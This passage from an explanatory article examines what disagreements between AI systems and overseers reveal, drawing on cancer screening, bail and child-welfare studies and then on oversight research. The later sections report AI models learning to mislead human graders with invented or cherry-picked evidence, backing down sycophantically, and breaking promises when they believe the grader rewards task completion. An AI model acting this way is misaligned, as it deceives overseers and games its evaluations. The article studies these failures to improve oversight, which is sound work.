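Here d is the disagreement rate, w is the share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong, and q is the share of agreements in which it is wrong. In the example, d is 0.09, w is 10/90 and q is 20/910, so the AI's true accuracy is 97 per cent.

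The FDA adds that resolving only the disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. This is true of sensitivity and specificity, because the number of true positives remains unknown. For yes/no questions, however, resolving the disagreements is enough to calculate the gap in overall accuracy, as the section on probability showed. In the example, the AI was 7 percentage points more accurate than the reviewer.

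## What happened where the truth came out later?

Adjudicators can miss the same things as the people whose disputes they settle. Later outcomes avoid this problem, because a tumour grows or a defendant misses a court date regardless of what anyone predicted. Four studies used later outcomes, or a substitute for them, to examine what happened when people overruled an algorithm. The overseers in one study noticed many of the algorithm's mistakes, but most of those in another would have done better by choosing at random.

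Outcomes bring a difficulty of their own, because the overseer's decision often determines whether anyone ever sees the outcome.

### Cancers that only the AI flagged

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI each read every mammogram without knowing the others' answers. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the images while able to see the AI's score and markings, and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Lunit, which makes the AI, helped fund the trial.

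A later analysis by the same team, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, sorted the flagged mammograms by who had flagged them. Multiplying the two percentages reported for each group gives the share of its flags that led to a confirmed cancer.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among women recalled | Confirmed cancers per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
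| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 10% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28% |

The panel recalled women about a third as often when only the AI had flagged them as when only one radiologist had. Cancer was more than six times as common among the women recalled on the AI's flag alone as among those recalled on one radiologist's. That ratio overstates how good the AI's flags were, because a panel that recalls fewer women recalls only those with the most suspicious images. Suppose 1,000 flagged mammograms include 10 cancers. A panel that recalls 140 of the women might find 9 of the cancers, so 6 per cent of the recalled women would have cancer. If it recalled only the 45 most suspicious cases, it might find 8 cancers, a rate of 18 per cent from the same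 flags.

Counting cancers per flag removes this effect. On that measure, a flag from the AI alone led to a confirmed cancer about twice as often as a flag from one radiologist alone. In the original trial, the AI alone flagged 1,898 mammograms, the panel recalled 87 of the women, and 19 had cancer. The radiologist's figure is based on roughly half as many cancers. With so few cases, chance could account for part of the difference.

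Both figures are also minimums, because women whom the panel did not recall had no biopsy. The panel did not recall about 95 per cent of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 86 per cent of those flagged only by one radiologist, so the AI's figure could rise slightly more. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to look for cancers that the panel had dismissed.

The panel had some reason to treat the two kinds of flag differently. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, two radiologists had already found nothing, whereas when only one radiologist flagged it, one other radiologist and the AI had found nothing. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing about the two negative human readings made the panel more likely to dismiss the AI's flag. They also acknowledge that the AI may detect signs that radiologists find harder to see.

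However, the panel seems to have given too much weight to the radiologists' flags. It recalled 57 per cent of the women flagged by both radiologists but not the AI, and only 39 per cent of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist, even though the second group had nearly seven times as many confirmed cancers per woman flagged. Missed cancers could close that gap only if about a fifth of the women in the first group who were not recalled had cancer, which is very unlikely.

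About 99 per cent of the flags raised only by the AI, and 99.5 per cent of those raised only by one radiologist, were not followed by a confirmed cancer, which is to be expected when so few women have the disease.

### Cancers that appeared after an override

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms, so they could find out what happened to women whom nobody recalled. They analysed images from 45,602 women at two London screening centres and followed the women's records for 39 months. This period covered interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a clear result, and next-round cancers, which the next routine screening finds three years later.

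The researchers compared each mammogram's two original readers with a pairing of the first reader and an AI from Google. One centre sent disagreements between readers to arbitration, while the other sent every recall. For the study, pairs drawn from 22 readers arbitrated these cases afresh and could see the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas.

In the table, "before" counts a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her, and "after" uses the arbitrators' decision.

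| | AI and one person, before | AI and one person, after | Two people, before | Two people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Cancers found at the original screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Next-round cancers | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

Before arbitration, adding the AI more than doubled the share of later cancers that at least one reader flagged. Arbitration removed most of that gain. It spared about 3,860 healthy women an unnecessary recall, but it also dismissed 117 cancers of all kinds that one of the readers had flagged, or about one cancer for every 33 false alarms avoided. A screening service might accept this trade, especially since further tests might not have found all of those cancers.

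An override is evidence of an AI error only if overseers overrule the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The arbitrators overruled the AI in 2,307 cases where the woman had no cancer and in 93 where she did, so 96 per cent of their overrides were right. But most of the women whom the AI flagged had no cancer, so even random overrides would usually have been right.

The AI's detection rates of 27 per cent for interval cancers and 29 per cent for next-round cancers imply that it flagged about 105 of the women whose cancers were found later. The arbitrators overruled it on 80 of them, or about 76 per cent. They also overruled 74 per cent of its false alarms. Because the two rates are so close, an override in this group of hard cases was almost no evidence that the AI was wrong.

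The arbitrators did much better with cancers found at the original screening, overruling only about 4 per cent of the AI's correct flags. This comparison favours people, because a cancer counts as found at screening only if the original human readers recalled the woman. Arbitrators with similar training would probably see the same signs those readers saw.

Some of the overruled flags were less impressive than they sound. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women whom the AI had correctly flagged but the arbitrators had not recalled.

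| Where the AI had put its boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| On the cancer, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
| On one of several cancers but not another | 4 |
| In the wrong place | 36 |

For those 36 women, the arbitrators may have looked at the marked area and correctly found nothing wrong there. RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* quotes a researcher's warning that scoring whole examinations can inflate an AI's sensitivity by crediting it for a box unrelated to the cancer. Two smaller studies found the same problem. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI marked the right place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, an AI gave a raised score to 10 interval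 cancers but marked the cancer in only 3.

Luck does not explain all the misplaced boxes. Google's AI flagged 7 per cent of the women without cancer and about 28 per cent of those with a later cancer. When Warren and colleagues counted only boxes in the right place, the AI still found 15 to 16 per cent of the later cancers. In the Stockholm trial, the AI marked the right place in all 19 cancers that it alone flagged. But the panel had chosen which of the AI-only flags to pursue, and it probably dismissed those where the marked area looked normal.

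The London arbitrators could also compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, while the AI analysed only the new images. Earlier images were available for 75 per cent of the women for whom the arbitrators overruled a correct flag, compared with about half of all the arbitrated cases that involved the AI. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators may have dismissed some cancers because they saw no change since the last screening. Useful information that the AI lacks can therefore lead an overseer to reject a correct answer.

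### When the decision hides the outcome

If a forum removes a suspicious advertisement for a rare valve, nobody learns whether the seller would have delivered the valve. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, meaning that outcomes are known only for cases that received a particular decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it arises wherever an organisation screens people to accept or reject them. The Stockholm trial had the same problem because only recalled women could have a biopsy.

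Bail is the standard example. A judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial, and only those who go home can miss a court date or commit a new offence. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants. The judge releases 80 of them, and 8 misbehave. If the judge had released the other 20, the total could have been anything from 8 to 28. It would be 10 if those 20 misbehaved at the same rate as the rest, but that assumption is wrong if the judge detained them because of a danger the algorithm's data did not show.

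*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of misconduct given what the records contain, from P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the same probability among people whom a judge released. We want to know the first but have data only for the second. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can often give only a range for how well an algorithm would do when decision makers see facts that the algorithm doesn't.

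We can learn more from differences between judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that a person whose outcome one decision maker would have hidden might have gone to another who would have revealed it.

### Judges who overruled a bail algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) applied this idea to 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large city on the American east coast. The algorithm added up points for factors such as age and previous arrests, and the judges could overrule it for any reason. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

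A strict judge may see less misconduct only because they release fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. As with the accuracy gap, the whole difference in misconduct comes from cases where the judge and the algorithm disagree.

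To answer that question, the researchers needed to know how the detained defendants would have behaved. Defendants arrested at the same time and place came before judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among those released, and extended the trend to a judge who releases everyone. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent if every defendant were released. They repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score. The algorithm recommended releasing just over 80 per cent of all defendants, and the estimate for that group was 13.8 per cent.

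By this measure, about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 10 per cent did better. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. For example, if a judge and the algorithm would each release 83 of 100 defendants, they might agree on 73 and differ on the other 10. A gap of that size would then mean about two more cases of misconduct among the 10 whom only the judge would release than among the 10 whom only the algorithm would release.

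About 69 per cent of judges did worse than random release would have, though the margin of error is wide. The average misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 15.9 per cent, higher than the 14.7 per cent estimated for all defendants. Taken at face value, this means the judges tended to detain people who were safer than average.

These results depend on extending the trend correctly. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each risk score, and assumed the best for the judges beyond that point, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the near-random assignment, the same data would have been consistent with any figure from 0 to 98 per cent, so the records alone could not have shown whether the judges' overrides helped or harmed.

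A judge might also have aims other than preventing misconduct, though the law in this city allowed judges to consider only that risk. The results were similar when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost. Other places may differ. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes a study of another bail tool whose recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions judges made without it, partly because the tool was too harsh.

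In Angelova and colleagues' study, the stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and did so for defendants with similar recorded histories. How often a judge disagreed with the algorithm therefore did not show whether the disagreements were good. Past results were more useful, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

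The two groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Weaker judges were less likely than stronger ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while stronger judges' rate barely changed.

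To test the value of this private information, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The information made the stronger judges more accurate than the model of their group, and the weaker judges less accurate than theirs.

### A fault in child-welfare scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later enter foster care or be the subject of another call. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool labelled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

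The county later discovered that a glitch had corrupted some of the tool's inputs, for instance by recording a family's history as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores from the corrected records and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most were equal or close, but some were far apart.

The workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. If a fifth of those calls were scored too low, a third of the ones they investigated would have been scored too low. A decision to investigate would then be useful, though far from conclusive, evidence of a fault.

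Scores that were too high were harder to spot. Workers refused to investigate 34 per cent of all calls with a "mandatory" label, and 43 per cent of those that had the label only because of the glitch. An overridden label was therefore only about 1.26 times as likely to be faulty as the average "mandatory" label (43/34). If 20 per cent of the labels were faulty, about 25 per cent of the overridden ones would be. Workers also had reasons to refuse other than a faulty score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

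The workers were not ignoring the tool, although a worker who ignored it completely would have produced a similar pattern, because the corrected score and a careful reading of the file both reflect the family's real history. Before the county introduced the tool, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls whose correct score met the "mandatory" threshold. Afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. They seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several.

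De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still see the original records. A worker could read about a family's earlier contact with the authorities even when the tool had counted it as zero. The workers had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed, so newer staff might not do as well.

This study measured errors against the score that the tool should have displayed, which is only a prediction. Workers who agreed with the corrected score could still have been wrong about the child. Later events provide some evidence on this. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to the family in more than half of the cases where the displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. However, offering services was also a human decision, and the agency made it only for calls that workers chose to investigate. *Ground(less)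 Truth* (2023) notes the same gap in foster care records.

### Why some overrides were better evidence than others

| Setting | What the overseers knew that the AI did not | How the AI went wrong | What "correct" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm screening | Two colleagues' readings and the woman's medical history | False alarms | A biopsy confirmed cancer, for recalled women only |
| London screening | Earlier mammograms | False alarms, and boxes in the wrong place | Cancer appeared within 39 months |
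| Bail | Details of the charge and the defendant's circumstances | A crude score that left out relevant facts | No missed court date or new arrest, for released defendants only |
| Child welfare | The call itself and the original records | Corrupted inputs | The score from corrected records |

The child-welfare workers had the easiest kind of error to catch, because the tool used wrong facts and the right ones were in a file they could open. The bail judges also knew additional facts, but they had to guess how much each one mattered, and most guessed badly. An override that points to a missing or false input is therefore better evidence of an AI error than one that gives different weight to facts whose importance nobody has tested.

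The London arbitrators were good at telling the AI's correct flags from its false alarms when a cancer was visible enough for the original readers to find, but they did no better than chance on cancers that appeared later, where the AI could have helped most.

Whether an override was a mistake sometimes depends on the question being asked. For the 36 London women with misplaced boxes, the arbitrators were wrong if the question is whether to recall the woman, since each had cancer or would develop it, but the AI was wrong if the question is whether the marked area contained the cancer.

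## Does agreement mean anything once each side has adapted to the other?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the AI and the overseer answer separately. In practice they often influence each other. The bail judges and the London arbitrators saw an algorithm's output before they decided, and developers often train an AI on its overseers' verdicts. Both kinds of influence make the two sides agree more, whether or not either becomes more accurate.

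### When the overseer sees the AI's answer first

In the earlier example, the AI was right on 97 per cent of messages and the reviewer on 90 per cent, with independent errors. They disagreed on 12.4 per cent of messages, and the reviewer approved 10 per cent of the AI's errors. If the forum now shows the reviewer the AI's verdict first, and the reviewer gives way at random in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, disagreement falls to 6.2 per cent. The accuracy of the reviewer's final answers rises to 93.5 per cent, because the AI is usually right in these disputes. But the reviewer becomes a weaker check on the AI, approving 55 per cent of its errors instead of 10 per cent.

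Real overseers may do better than chance at choosing when to defer to an AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested this with three professors of ear medicine and ten residents (doctors in specialist training). Each diagnosed 100 images of eardrums as chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI was right on 95 of the 100.

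The clinicians' unaided diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 cases. The table shows what the clinicians did in those cases at the second reading.

| Clinicians | Initial disagreements | Accepted the AI's diagnosis | Correct after accepting | Correct after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 65.8% | 96.0% | 42.3% |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84.0% | 96.8% | 46.7% |
| Junior residents | 236 | 79.7% | 95.2% | 16.7% |
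| All | 499 | 79.2% | 95.9% | 31.7% |

These figures also give a range for how often the AI was wrong. It must have been wrong in the 16 cases where a clinician accepted its diagnosis and ended up wrong, and in the 33 where a clinician rejected it and ended up right. It was wrong in at most 65 cases, because there were 13 clinicians and five images that it misjudged. The AI was therefore wrong in only 10 to 13 per cent of initial disagreements. When the clinician had seen its diagnosis and still rejected it, the AI was wrong 32 to 47 per cent of the time. A disagreement that remains after the clinician has seen the AI's diagnosis is much better evidence against the AI, although the AI was still right in more than half of those cases.

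Some clinicians also changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones, 46 in all. Only 13 of the original diagnoses had differed from the AI's. Those changes could be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, or of anchoring, where an answer people have already seen pulls their judgement towards it. The other 33 had matched the AI's diagnosis, so its advice can hardly have caused those changes. Yi and colleagues attribute them to clinicians varying from one reading to the next.

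The rates still suggest that bad advice did harm. Clinicians abandoned about 4 per cent of the correct diagnoses that the AI agreed with, but about 30 per cent of those it contradicted (13 of between 41 and 48). Part of the difference may arise because clinicians are also less sure about images that mislead an AI. Everyone did the unaided reading first, so some of the 384 corrected errors could come from practice. The study also used only images on which two experienced specialists had agreed, which probably removed the hardest ones.

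An AI can also mislead an overseer by failing to flag a problem. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a test with 60 mammograms, on 14 of which the AI had missed a cancer. Radiologists found 71 per cent of those cancers without the AI and 39 per cent with it. On another 14 mammograms, where the AI had raised a false alarm, median specificity was higher with the AI (39 per cent) than without it (21 per cent). The samples are small, but they suggest that radiologists examined the AI's flags critically and relied too much on the absence of a flag. Forum reviewers with the same habit would miss some violations that they would otherwise have flagged alone, and the log would record more agreement on the violations that the AI misses.

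### Approval after a check that could not fail

Overseers can also actively check an AI's work without learning anything about whether it is right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits code itself. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the built-in checks did not catch. Participants knew that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code.

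They finished 71 tasks with a hidden defect:

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the built-in checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect, including two found by other means | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and the planted defect made it ignore refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with cancelled charges would not reveal it.

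An overseer's approval is evidence that an answer is correct only to the extent that the overseer would have been less likely to approve a faulty one. Someone who only reruns the supplied example will approve the billing code whether or not it handles refunds, so their approval is not evidence that it does. In 79 per cent of the tasks where participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

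A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, people overseeing an AI that rarely fails will check it least carefully when its errors are hardest to see.

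### Why the first answer matters

Once a reviewer has seen the AI's verdict, their answer depends on that verdict as well as on the message and their own judgment. If they copy the verdict, their agreement is no evidence that it is right. The final log records the same answer whether the reviewer reached it independently or copied it from the AI.

In the ear study, clinicians disagreed with the AI in 38 per cent of cases when they diagnosed unaided, but in only about 11 per cent after seeing its answers. Someone who had only the final diagnoses could have concluded that the clinicians had independently confirmed nearly nine tenths of the AI's answers.

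The aided answer can still be the better one to act on. Clinicians were right in 64 per cent of cases without the AI and 90 per cent with it. Recording the unaided answer and then the aided one preserves the information in both, because nobody can reconstruct the unaided answer from the aided one. Even unaided answers may not stay independent, since a reviewer who has read thousands of the AI's verdicts may have picked up its habits. Yi and colleagues warn that regular use of diagnostic AI during training could affect how doctors develop their skills, though their study could not test this.

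### When the AI learns from the overseer's answers

Now suppose the reviewer works alone, and the forum treats every disagreement as an AI error and retrains the AI on the reviewer's answers. If the AI is 97 per cent accurate and the reviewer is 90 per cent accurate, the reviewer is wrong in 78 per cent of their disagreements, and each of those wrong answers teaches the AI a mistake.

If retraining makes the AI adopt the reviewer's answer in a share t of their disagreements, whichever side was right, its accuracy changes by:

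change in AI accuracy = t(h − a)

Training of this kind moves the AI's accuracy towards the overseer's, whether the AI starts out more or less accurate. An AI that was 80 per cent accurate would gain 5 points if it deferred to this reviewer in half of their disagreements, while the AI that was 97 per cent accurate would lose 3.5. In both cases the disagreement rate would halve.

Three different changes could halve the disagreement between the 97 per cent AI and this reviewer.

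| What changed | AI accuracy | Reviewer accuracy | Disagreement rate | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 97% | 90% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| The reviewer improves independently | 97% | 96.6% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| The reviewer gives way to the AI half the time | 97% | 93.5% | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| The AI learns to give way to the reviewer half the time | 93.5% | 90% | 6.2% | 5.5% |

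The second and last rows have the same disagreement rate, but an answer both sides agree on is about 50 times as likely to be wrong in the last row. Agreement can still be informative, but only to someone who knows how the two sides came to agree.

### What a strong model copies from a weak one

Real training makes an AI give way to its reviewer more on some questions than on others. The AI can learn the reviewer's consistent mistakes much more easily than occasional slips, which follow no pattern. A capable model may also already recognise the right answers and use the labels mainly to work out which task it should do.

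*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an early OpenAI study, tested the extent of this. The researchers trained small models on correct labels, then trained much larger models on the small models' answers. They measured how much of the gap between the small model's performance and the larger model's potential performance with correct labels the larger model closed. A larger model that only matched the small one would score 0 per cent.

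The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap, but they closed only about 10 per cent of it when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like human oversight.

The students also copied mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they repeated some of its errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have closed another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

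Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the share of the gap closed on language tasks rose from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly because the student copied fewer of its errors. The method did slightly worse when the student was only a little stronger than its supervisor, as expected, because confidence helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

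The researchers pointed out that their students had probably never learned how small models make mistakes, whereas advanced models may have learned a great deal about how people make them. That would make a human overseer's errors easier to imitate. This difference may matter more today, since the models they used are now old.

### The misfit theorem

A student that still disagrees with its supervisor after training has declined to copy something. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions this remaining disagreement, which they call the misfit, is a minimum for how much the student has improved on its supervisor:

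student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Each error is the average squared distance from the correct answers, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's. The theorem requires that:

- The answers are numbers.
- The student chooses from a convex set of rules, meaning that any weighted average of two available rules is also available. This holds if developers adjust only a model's final linear layer.
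- The correct rule is in that set.
- The student finds the rule in the set that is closest to the supervisor's answers, averaged over all cases and not just a sample.

The proof is geometric. Each rule is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the two rules' answers. The student is the point in its set nearest to the supervisor. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor. In the triangle formed by the three points, the side opposite that angle runs from the supervisor to the truth, so its squared length is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

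For example, suppose the forum's AI scores messages for severity from 0 to 10 and has to give two similar messages the same score. Both deserve a 5. The reviewer gives the first a 9 and the second a 5, and the AI, trained on those scores, gives both a 7. The reviewer's average squared error is 8 and the AI's is 4, so the AI's error is lower by exactly the misfit, which is also 4. But the reviewer was right about the second message and the AI was wrong. The theorem is about average error, so it can't be used to determine who is right about a particular message.

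The average can also mislead if one of the theorem's conditions fails. Suppose the first message really deserved a 9. The reviewer now has no errors and the AI is worse by 4, yet every score and the misfit are the same as before. The theorem no longer applies because the correct rule distinguishes between the two messages, which the AI cannot do. The forum would need the right answers to know which situation it was in.

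Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that this problem remains even with unlimited unlabelled data. They construct two possible worlds, and the supervisors and trained students give the same answers in one world as in the other. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a misfit of 1 in both, but its average squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. In at least one of the worlds, any method that uses only these answers will be wrong at least half the time about whether training helped. They also prove that a limited number of correct labels can resolve the question.

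*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification, where a model gives a probability for each answer. This version requires a training method that measures the gap between student and supervisor in the opposite direction from standard practice. It guarantees an improvement in cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. A model can improve on that measure without getting more yes/no verdicts right.

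*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirements that the set be convex and contain the correct rule. Its inequality holds on average over repeated training runs and adds an error term, so it guarantees an improvement only if the misfit is larger than that term. One factor in the term is the student's own distance from the truth, which is unknown in a forum without correct answers. The term is zero if the student matches the average of all the supervisors that could have produced it, but that average generally can't be computed directly.

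These results do weaken the case for treating disagreement as failure. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger constraints during training, and early stopping as common explanations for why students outperform their supervisors. Each can keep the student from reproducing all of its supervisor's errors. A forum that kept training its AI until it matched the reviewer on everything would remove any advantage the AI had over the reviewer.

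### When the AI learns what wins approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward an AI for answers that people rate highly, or that a separate model predicts they would rate highly. The AI can then increase agreement either by giving better answers or by making the same answers more convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported the second outcome with two small models. People judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each question about a long story and ten for each computer program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On the story questions, with a reward designed for that task, people's approval of wrong answers rose from 41 to 65 per cent. Their overall error rate in judging answers rose from 43 to 58.5 per cent, which is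 worse than chance on questions with two options. The trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence.

This study is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it appears. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that assigned the rewards never saw the stories. When they reran one of the three settings with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, but they did not repeat the human evaluations. The original result therefore shows most clearly what can happen when a grader cannot check the facts. Overseers face this danger when their AI handles material too long or technical for them to read.

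*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different test. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top rating, but the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements.

If an AI changes its answer when a reviewer asks it to reconsider, that doesn't necessarily mean its first answer was wrong. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may have learned that people usually question wrong answers. It may therefore back down even when the person is mistaken, which looks the same to the reviewer as a real correction.

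An AI can also make the grader's approval its goal, which is hard to detect while the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish this goal from that of doing what the developers want. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

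| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests where the preferences concerned only style, such as which quotation marks to use, though its strength varied by test. Because the versions had no safety training, the percentages don't show how a released model would behave.

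On the forum, an AI that follows the written policy and one that predicts the reviewer's verdict will give the same answer whenever the reviewer applies the policy correctly. They differ only when the reviewer makes a mistake that the AI can recognize. In those cases, training on the reviewer's verdicts rewards the AI that repeats the mistake.

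## How should oversight use disagreement where there is no answer key?

A forum with no list of correct answers can still learn a lot from disagreements between its AI and its reviewer. It has to collect the answers in the right order and choose carefully which cases to investigate:

1. Record the reviewer's answer before showing the AI's.
2. Add another rater whose mistakes are likely to be different.
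3. Sort the disagreements by who flagged the message and by type of case.
4. Set aside cases that the rule doesn't settle.
5. Investigate the remaining disagreements in depth, or a random sample if there are too many.
6. Investigate a random sample of the agreements too.

### Collecting the answers

The reviewer has to answer before seeing the AI's answer, for the reasons given in the previous section. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate. In some conditions, seeing the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions because people anchored on it.

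Anyone who later investigates a case also needs to judge it before seeing other answers. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers examined 400 randomly chosen cases without seeing the reference answers, the AI models' judgements or one another's answers. They discussed their differences only afterwards.

Another rater can be a second AI model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap version in which the second model only reads the first model's answer. They measured how improbable the wording was according to the second model:

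cross-model perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word or word fragment)

A perplexity of 1 means the second model would have predicted every word with certainty, and higher values mean more disagreement. The researchers calculated the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the chance averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct gave only about 0.52.

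On MMLU, the signal was no better when the second model was much more accurate than the first. Two models of the same size from different developers produced one of the best scores, 0.90. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, a more accurate second model did help. When Qwen-7B read answers from Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, the score fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85 on the same questions. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that the two models share.

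These models were small, and the second was never less accurate than the first, so the results don't cover an overseer weaker than the AI. An overseer's independent answer is also more useful than its reading of the AI's answer. On school mathematics problems, comparing the two models' own answers scored 0.90, while perplexity, which relies on reading the other model's answer, scored 0.62.

### Sorting the disagreements

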